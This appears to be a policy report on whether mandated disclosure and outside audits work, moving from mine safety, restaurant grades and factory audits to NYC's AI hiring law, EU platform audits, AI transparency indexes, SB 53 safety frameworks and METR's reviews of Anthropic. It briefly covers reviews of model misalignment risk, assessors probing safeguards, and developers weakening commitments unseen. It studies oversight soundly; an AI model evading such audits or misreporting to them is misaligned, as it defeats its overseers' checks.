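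In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Three months later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law with a section that requires mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. Federal inspectors already recorded safety violations, and the government already published them online. The law added no new information or checks, but it brought the existing records to people who read financial reports.

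Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) used this rule to measure the effect of wider circulation alone. They compared mines whose owners had to follow it with mines whose owners didn't, before and after it took effect. As Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study covered 151 SEC-registered owners. At their mines, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Output per worker also fell, according to the abstract of the published version in Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* The lower output is a drawback, but it also suggests that the mines changed how they worked and didn't just improve their paperwork.

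Investors did react to the disclosures. An early version of the research, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, examined reports of "imminent danger" orders, which inspectors issue when miners must leave a hazardous area at once. Companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an order, which is $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion. Managers who expect such a loss have a reason to prevent further orders.

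The drop in citations is stronger evidence than the drop in injuries, because mines report their own injuries and could have started leaving some out. Listed companies may also have faced more public pressure than private ones after the explosion, even without the new rule. Still, publication seems to have changed behaviour without any new verification, which makes the study a useful counterpart to the trial in Gujarat, where verification changed behaviour without publication.

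A British rule on greenhouse gases gave a similar result. Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the United Kingdom have had to state their emissions in their annual reports. Many of their power stations and factories already reported emissions under the EU's carbon-trading system, which requires an outside check. In a 2021 study, Benedikt Downar and colleagues used those figures to compare the British companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross profit margins. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power generators in 2013, so the result is most convincing for companies in other industries.

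Both rules required the republication of figures that someone outside the company had already checked. Few such figures exist for AI, so a law that made developers put their safety records in their annual reports would mostly circulate the developers' own claims, unless it also required someone to check them.

### What EU sustainability law now requires

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required companies both to publish broad sustainability reports and to obtain limited assurance on them, the lower of the two levels that accountants use. The first group reported in 2025, covering 2024. The EU then passed a "stop-the-clock" law in 2025 that postponed the duty for companies that hadn't started reporting (A&O Shearman, *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ*, 2026).

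The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) permanently exempted most of these companies from the reporting duty. The duty now covers only companies with more than €450 million in yearly turnover and more than 1,000 employees on average. Smaller companies can report voluntarily. The directive took effect on 18 March 2026, and member states have about a year to write it into national law. According to BDO's *EC adopts delegated acts on revised ESRSs and on voluntary standard* (2026), the European Commission finalised its revision of the detailed reporting standards on 3 July.

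Limited assurance remains compulsory for the companies still covered (Accountancy Europe, 2026). But the EU has dropped its plan to write standards for reasonable assurance, the higher level, to avoid raising companies' costs. It has also given the Commission until 1 July 2027 to adopt a common standard for limited assurance, nine months later than first planned.

Companies will therefore have been paying for compulsory checks for more than two years before there is a common EU standard for carrying them out. They have complained about the checkers' work, and the directive acknowledges that the lack of a standard contributed to the problem. It also mentions a risk that checkers encourage companies to report more than they need to, which is understandable without a standard for how much is enough. An AI law that made audits compulsory before anyone had agreed on standards could lead to similar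 complaints and perhaps a similar retreat.

The directive's treatment of secrets is a better model for AI. A company may leave out trade secrets, classified information, and facts that would endanger people's privacy or security. Under certain conditions, it may also leave out information that would seriously damage its commercial position. These omissions are subject to assurance, so an outsider can check whether the company had a valid reason. An outsider could check an AI developer's redacted safety report in the same way, so readers wouldn't have to trust the developer's own explanation for the redactions.

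Another change lets suppliers with up to 1,000 employees refuse to give a reporting company more information than the voluntary standard covers, and lets the company fill gaps with estimates. This spares small firms many questionnaires, but it will make some harms harder to see, because some of the worst working conditions are in small factories.

### Do people use what the law makes companies disclose?

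*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that laws usually fail when they require businesses or professionals to give people standard information, such as the terms of a loan or the risks of an operation, before a decision. For disclosure to work, legislators have to choose the right facts, the business or professional has to present them properly, and the reader has to notice, understand and use them. If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time, all five succeed only 33% of the time. The paper adds that disclosure is politically easy, so legislators may choose it over rules that would work better.

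They say that failure is inherent in mandatory disclosure, though they don't claim that information never helps anyone. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that this ignores many cases where disclosure seems to work. For years the favourite example was the hygiene grade posted in restaurant windows.

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving every restaurant it inspected a grade card, usually an A, B or C, and many of its cities made restaurants display the card. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue hadn't depended on its hygiene score before the cards, but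 afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B.

The most famous finding about restaurant grades was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness. In 1998 these admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials often cited the finding.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the original study after designing their own grading trial near Seattle. They collected many more years of data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the original study's data began. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Salmonella caused 61% of the food-related admissions in the original study, so the end of the outbreak could look like a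 benefit of the grades. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County and in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants.

| Year | Los Angeles County (grades from January 1998) | Orange County (no grades) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

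Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if it had introduced grades in 1998. They found an equally large effect, even though the policy didn't exist there. They also found that the original statistical model wrongly assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other was rising. Correcting this, with Southern California as the comparison, changed the estimated effect of the grades from a 24% drop to roughly zero.

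Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a published reply, which still found a clear decline relative to central and northern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved restaurants across Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that San Diego is about 120 miles from Los Angeles. Inspectors also needed months to reach the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared gradually and in Los Angeles first. But the decline had begun in 1994 and was nearly identical across the region.

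Ho and his co-authors make the stronger case. Jin and Leslie accept that the corrected model is more trustworthy, and a contaminated egg supply explains the regional pattern much more easily than restaurant grade cards in one county. The grades may still have prevented some illness, but the Los Angeles data can't show that they did.

Nobody in this exchange overturned the finding on revenue, and that finding counts against the claim that people ignore disclosure. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study carried out with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, provides further evidence against it. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced it by another 9%, and restaurants that got a warning were less likely to get a second one.

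The grades may not have measured the right thing. Jin and Leslie recognised that scores might have risen because inspectors became more lenient, and they used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens had become cleaner. *Fudging the Nudge*, a 2012 article by Ho on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems in how grading worked in practice, including large differences between inspectors. A later study of New York was more favourable. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began. Lenient inspectors could also explain that increase, so the evidence on illness matters more, but salmonella outbreaks make that evidence hard to interpret in New York too.

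Ben-Shahar and Schneider are therefore wrong about restaurant customers, who read a single letter grade when they need it and act on it. Their argument is much stronger against a 200-page safety report written for chatbot users. It doesn't apply to the mining rule, where the important readers were investors and managers who study such documents for a living. A long AI safety report could work the same way if regulators, insurers and rival developers read it closely, even if the public never reads it.

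### What factory auditors write down

Clothing brands and other companies that buy from distant factories usually want to know about working conditions before journalists do. Thousands of them use private auditors, who visit factories and record violations of the buyer's code of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all from one large auditing firm, covering nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries.

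Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when someone on the team had audited the same factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors recheck problems they already know about and may grow friendly with the managers. Teams with less experience or training also recorded fewer violations. Experienced auditors learn, for example, how to tell that a factory employs children even when none are there on the day of the audit.

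All-male audit teams recorded fewer violations than teams that included a woman. One possible reason is that many factory workers are women and may speak more freely to another woman, though counts of violations can't establish that.

The study's obvious weakness is that nobody knows how many violations each factory really had. A low count on a second visit might mean that managers had fixed problems. Short and colleagues had no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks, so their results are better evidence of what predicts a long list of violations than of which lists are accurate.

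In 2012 auditors wrongly certified that a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks a fire there killed more than 250 people, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids.

These findings suggest that rotating AI auditors should involve changing the people as well as the firms. A developer could hire a new testing company and still be examined by the same evaluator as last year, if she has moved to that company. The drawback of rotation is that a new evaluator needs time to learn a complicated system.

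### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that an estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women received. European law required an outside body to approve the implants before sale, and from 1997 PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. TÜV Rheinland examined the implants' design documents, which named an approved medical silicone gel, and assessed PIP's quality system, the procedures its factory was supposed to follow. This approval allowed PIP to put the CE mark on the implants and sell them throughout Europe.

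PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial materials and prepare false records. TÜV Rheinland didn't examine PIP's business records or have finished implants tested. In March 2010, French government inspectors following up on reports of ruptured implants uncovered the fraud at the factory.

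The main failure was in access, since TÜV Rheinland relied on evidence that PIP controlled. An auditor who compared PIP's purchases of approved gel with its sales of implants could have seen that they didn't match. Better still, the auditor could have asked the gel's supplier how much it had sold to PIP.

The certificate's scope was also too narrow. It covered a design and a set of procedures, while patients reasonably took it to mean that the implant in their body was safe. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by a German patient, that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but did have to act on signs that a device might not comply with the rules. The patient lost her case in Germany, but in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

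Incentives may have contributed, because PIP chose its certifier and paid the fees, but PIP's deception would also have fooled an honest certifier who followed the same routine. Adverse selection, in which the worst companies are the most eager to be certified, played little part because every manufacturer needed the CE mark.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. An AI auditor could similarly buy access to a model as an ordinary customer and compare its answers with those of the version the developer supplied for the audit.

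### Privacy seals on websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a certifier of privacy practices. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had the seal with hundreds of thousands of other popular sites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. He found that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy (5.4%, compared with 2.5% of the others).

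This was mainly adverse selection. A famous bookshop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot. Suppose 2.5% of sites are dishonest, and 11% of those apply for a seal, compared with 5% of honest sites. If the certifier accepts everyone, about 5.3% of the sites with a seal are dishonest, close to what Edelman found. If it rejects four in five of the dishonest applicants, the share falls to 1.1%, and the seal becomes useful because sites that have it are less likely to be dishonest than sites in general.

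Weak checks thus made the adverse selection possible. TRUSTe earned its fees from the sites it certified, so rejecting them cost it money. It also looked mostly at whether a site had a privacy policy and followed it, so a site could pass and still send its customers spam. Lack of inside access was a smaller obstacle, since SiteAdvisor found the faults by visiting the sites from outside. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

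Edelman found no such problem with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which checked applicants more strictly and whose certified sites were slightly more trustworthy than average. Voluntary certificates can work, but only if the check deters the companies that most want to rely on the certifier's reputation instead of their own. An AI certifier could help buyers judge whether its check does this by publishing how many applicants it rejects.

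## How existing AI audit and disclosure rules have worked

Privacy seals were voluntary for websites, but in July 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 began requiring employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias every year and to publish the results. No other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms, so the law offers an unusually long record of how companies respond.

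The law requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion to hire an independent auditor, post a summary of the audit on their website and tell applicants that software will assess them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

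### How the bias audit works

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's "impact ratio" by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, this ratio should be at least 0.8. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
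| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.70 |

The rate is 38% for all men and 32% for all women, a ratio of 0.84. The figures for white and Black applicants are the same. An auditor who checked sex and race only separately would therefore miss the problem facing Black women.

Missing data can hide a problem too. Suppose another 60 applicants left the question about sex blank and the software shortlisted 12 of them. If all 60 were women, the women's rate would fall to 76 out of 260, or 29%, and the ratio to 0.77. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits published under the law up to November 2024 and found that missing data could often put a tool below the four-fifths threshold.

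Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top ten scorers, and eight of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

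*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can also exclude some past data, such as data from a particular period, if they disclose the exclusion.

### How employers could decide the law didn't apply

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

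The hospital ranks applicants with software. If the ranking counts for 40% of its decision and the interview for 60%, the law doesn't apply. If the hospital splits that 60% equally between the interview and references, the ranking becomes the heaviest criterion and the hospital needs an audit. The software is the same in both cases, and applicants can't see the weights. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, an article by an employment law firm, explains that the law doesn't cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role.

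For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, during the law's first months. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City.

An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that its software is out of scope, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether the missing audit is a violation. The study therefore doesn't show that about 95% of employers broke the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

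The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Even so, the law depends on applicants finding this information, and trained students usually couldn't find it.

In the audits that employers did publish, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. This may be because employers withheld worse results, rather than because the software is fair. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several of the auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching.

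Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might help the person suing. Silence also does little damage to an employer's reputation, since applicants can't tell whether the employer is hiding an audit or never needed one. The unraveling that economists predict, in which firms disclose because silence looks like bad news, is therefore unlikely to start.

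The law may have had some benefit that the published audits don't capture. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers reconsider whether they need the software. They can't say whether applicants are better off, because nobody has measured how biased the human alternative is.

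### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit described enforcement as "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

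The department relied on complaints to find violations. It received two in two years, and when state auditors test-called the city's helpline, operators misdirected about three quarters of the calls. A low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers obeyed the law, because few applicants know that software has rejected them. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing.

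The state's auditors also checked 32 companies themselves and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the companies might have a good explanation, but the difference is too large to blame on the law's wording, since both sets of reviewers were applying the same law.

Better enforcement would not bring more employers within the law's scope. Suppose 100 employers use ranking software, 60 of them arrange their hiring so that the law doesn't apply, and 10 of the other 40 publish an audit. Perfect enforcement would raise the number of published audits from 10 to 40, but the 60 employers outside the law still wouldn't have to publish one. To reach them, the city would have to change the definition. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says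 it uses the result, and collecting all the audits in one public repository. An employer that used such a system without filing an audit would then clearly be breaking the law.

The city agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still warning employers about the enforcement gaps the audit had found. It also described a different approach in Illinois, which since January 2026 has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned uses that discriminate. New York City only asks employers to measure discriminatory outcomes. State legislators in New York have proposed bills that would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors, which would make enforcement less dependent on one city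 department.

City government has a similar problem with its own software. Agencies report the algorithmic tools they use under a separate rule, Local Law 35, and the Comptroller has criticised the city for relying on what they choose to report. A spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the latest report listed a record number of tools. Agencies may be using more AI, reporting it better, or both.

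### Audits of the largest online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 makes clear which large online platforms must be audited. The European Commission names each platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A named company can't decide that the rules don't apply to it, so a missing audit is plainly a violation. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes how the Act followed more than a decade of mostly voluntary codes on matters such as hate speech and disinformation.

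These companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content, and undergo an independent audit every year. The audits matter for AI because they cover recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts or videos each user sees.

The platform chooses and pays its own auditor. The Act bars fees that depend on the result, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same platform, and excludes firms that recently sold related services to the platform. These limits are sensible, but Gujarat had similar ones before the trial there. Auditors had to rotate, and most still wrote what the plants wanted.

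The auditor gives one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that any opinion other than "positive" must come with specific recommendations and a timetable. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), the platform must then act on them, which Local Law 144 does not require.

The first reports came out in late 2024. Ernst & Young (EY) audited Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, among others, and KPMG audited TikTok. The auditors typically assessed each of the Act's duties separately, found the platform compliant with most of them and criticised it on a few. Platforms can remove confidential details before the reports are published.

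*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined how auditors tested three of the Act's rules on algorithms in four of these first reports, which averaged about 45 pages each. The paper recommends algorithmic auditing, which means testing what the system does instead of relying on the company's description of it. For example, the Act requires platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. An auditor can confirm in a few minutes that the setting exists. To find out whether it works, she would have to run test accounts with different histories and check whether their feeds still differ when the setting is on.

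Sampling is another weakness. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) looks at how auditors should sample content and judge whether it is legal. If an auditor checks 50 decisions to remove posts and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. On a platform that makes a million such decisions a month, that would be 60,000 mistakes. Checking 3,000 decisions and finding no mistakes would lower the upper limit to about 0.1%, but a lawyer might have to read every post.

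Platforms published a second round of reports in late 2025. *Beyond the Checkbox* doesn't cover these later audits, and they may not have the same faults, since the first auditors had no earlier examples to follow.

The Act also gives the Commission powers that New York City's department lacks in practice. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaking transparency rules, after an investigation it had opened itself almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. The Act's weak point is therefore more likely to be its criteria than its enforcement powers, because neither the auditor nor the platform has a settled test for whether a company has done enough about a "systemic risk".

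### What AI developers disclose voluntarily

Most AI developers have had no comparable duty to publish, so their behaviour shows what voluntary disclosure achieves. The best measure of this disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have compiled since 2023. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company then had a chance to correct its score, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

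| Company | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New |
| xAI | 14 | New |

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41. Most of the fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The four new companies average only about 22. For the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by about six points. Even that comparison is rough, because the researchers raised their standards and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged.

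A clearer sign of decline is that fewer companies cooperated. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. When a company refused, the researchers searched for public information themselves, with help from an AI agent. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably explains part of its 37-point fall.

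Companies were much more willing to publish their models' capabilities than their risks. Twelve of the 13 published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Only IBM published a risk test in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much a high score reflects memorised answers.

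Business customers seem to make companies disclose more. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses score 68 on average, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers score 30. This fits the theory that buyers demand information when they bear some of the harm. But Amazon's score of 39 shows that business customers don't guarantee openness. With so few companies, the pattern could also have other causes. IBM's score is more informative because it shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models.

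The index measures how much companies report, not how safe their models are. A company earns points for publishing its risk tests even if the results are alarming, while a company with a harmless model can score only 14. On some indicators, a company that doesn't have the information can earn the point by saying so and naming who does. This is a good rule for regulators to copy because it distinguishes companies that lack information from those that withhold it.

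### Safety frameworks in the first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. The framework sets out how a developer will test its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if a test goes badly. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, asked whether readers can tell what developers changed in their frameworks. He collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, most of them written before SB 53 took effect, and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered or how firmly it bound the company. Replacing "we will test" with "we may test" would count.

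Developers' own accounts of their revisions omitted 30% of the material changes and described another 34% too vaguely to make clear what had changed or in which direction. About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Developers omitted or only vaguely described 70% of those changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no one besides Zhu coded the changes independently. A change that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another counted as weaker, which inflates the 75%. Weakening a commitment can also be sensible, such as when a developer drops a test that has become useless, but readers can't judge that unless they know about the change.

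Companies varied widely in how they disclosed changes to their frameworks. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing each changed word for every revision to its main framework from version 2.2 onward. xAI did not publish a description of what changed in any of its four revisions. In nine cases, developers replaced a document with a changed text under the same web address or version number. Anthropic also published a list of changes to its separate legal compliance framework, but outsiders cannot check the list because the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions.

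SB 53's requirement that developers justify changes to their frameworks doesn't solve this, because a developer can explain a revision in general terms and leave out an important deletion. Zhu proposes making developers list every change. This would take little work, since a company that has both versions can produce a marked-up copy in minutes. Legislators could strengthen the rule this way without hiring inspectors.

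Checking whether developers keep their commitments is much harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions, much as New York City relied on complaints. Zhu's study covers only the text of the frameworks, so it can't show whether a developer ran the tests it promised or reported the results accurately.

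Outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of these models if nobody checks its reports. The paper argues that developers have little incentive to understate them, because regulators could later use their published frameworks and reports against them. That seems too optimistic, because this threat deters a company only if someone is likely to discover that its reports are false, and the company holds most of the evidence about its internal models.

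## Outside reviews of the leading AI developers

Some developers have let outsiders examine their internal models and records, usually under a private contract. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how this works among the forum's members, which develop the most capable models. A company tests its own model first and may then bring in an outside assessor. The company decides when to do this and how much to show the assessor.

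The forum describes three kinds of work an assessor can do. She can confirm the company's own tests, by rerunning them or by checking whether their design and results support the company's conclusion. She can test the same safety claim with her own methods, such as trying to break the model's safeguards. Finally, she can supply skills the company lacks, as when a biologist writes questions about pathogens. An assessor who does this third kind of work is closer to a contractor than an auditor, so a press release that mentions "external testing" may not describe an independent check.

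An assessor who reviews only a test's design can't tell whether someone ran the test incorrectly. To rerun it, she needs a nearly identical copy of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. The forum admits that these are often difficult to obtain, that few organisations can do this work, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most outside assessments still relied on public information and on products anyone could use. The public rarely sees the contracts that grant assessors deeper access, so it can't tell whether a company had the right to soften or withhold a bad result.

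### Which levels of assurance are feasible

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, an auditor has to take less on trust. At AAL-2, for example, she might read the records of a release decision or check how the company divides its computing power.

The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and AAL-2 as achievable soon at the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, partly because nobody has worked out how to show auditors everything they need without endangering a company's secrets. One proposal is to let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive files on the company's premises. Another is to have an AI system summarise files that no outsider may read. The auditor would then need a way to check that the summary was faithful, especially if the company had supplied the AI.

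### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, several times since 2025. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a pre-release evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published all three within ten weeks, but on very different terms.

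| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment section of the August report, October | The internal version of the report and nothing else | Could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing |
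| Speed of AI research, November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |

METR had little means of contradicting Anthropic in the September and October reviews, because Anthropic supplied most of the evidence as summaries. Even so, a review of documents can expose a weak argument. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a staff survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one such mistake would shift the result by five percentage points.

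METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It found that the report alone didn't justify that conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A pass/fail certificate wouldn't have shown that METR accepted the report's conclusion but not its justification. This matters because a company that reaches the right answer by a poor method may get the next one wrong.

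### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The November assessment went much further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that METR staff were getting "employee-like access" and would publish their results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six of them worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

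The research had begun before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, although it used Anthropic's models for free. The research resembles AAL-2 in depth of access, but it covered only one question about the company.

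METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how the analyst handles the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

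The internal data also helped METR judge what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. But METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. An outsider with access only to the released models could have measured their scores but would have had much less basis for explaining them.

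### What the August report understated

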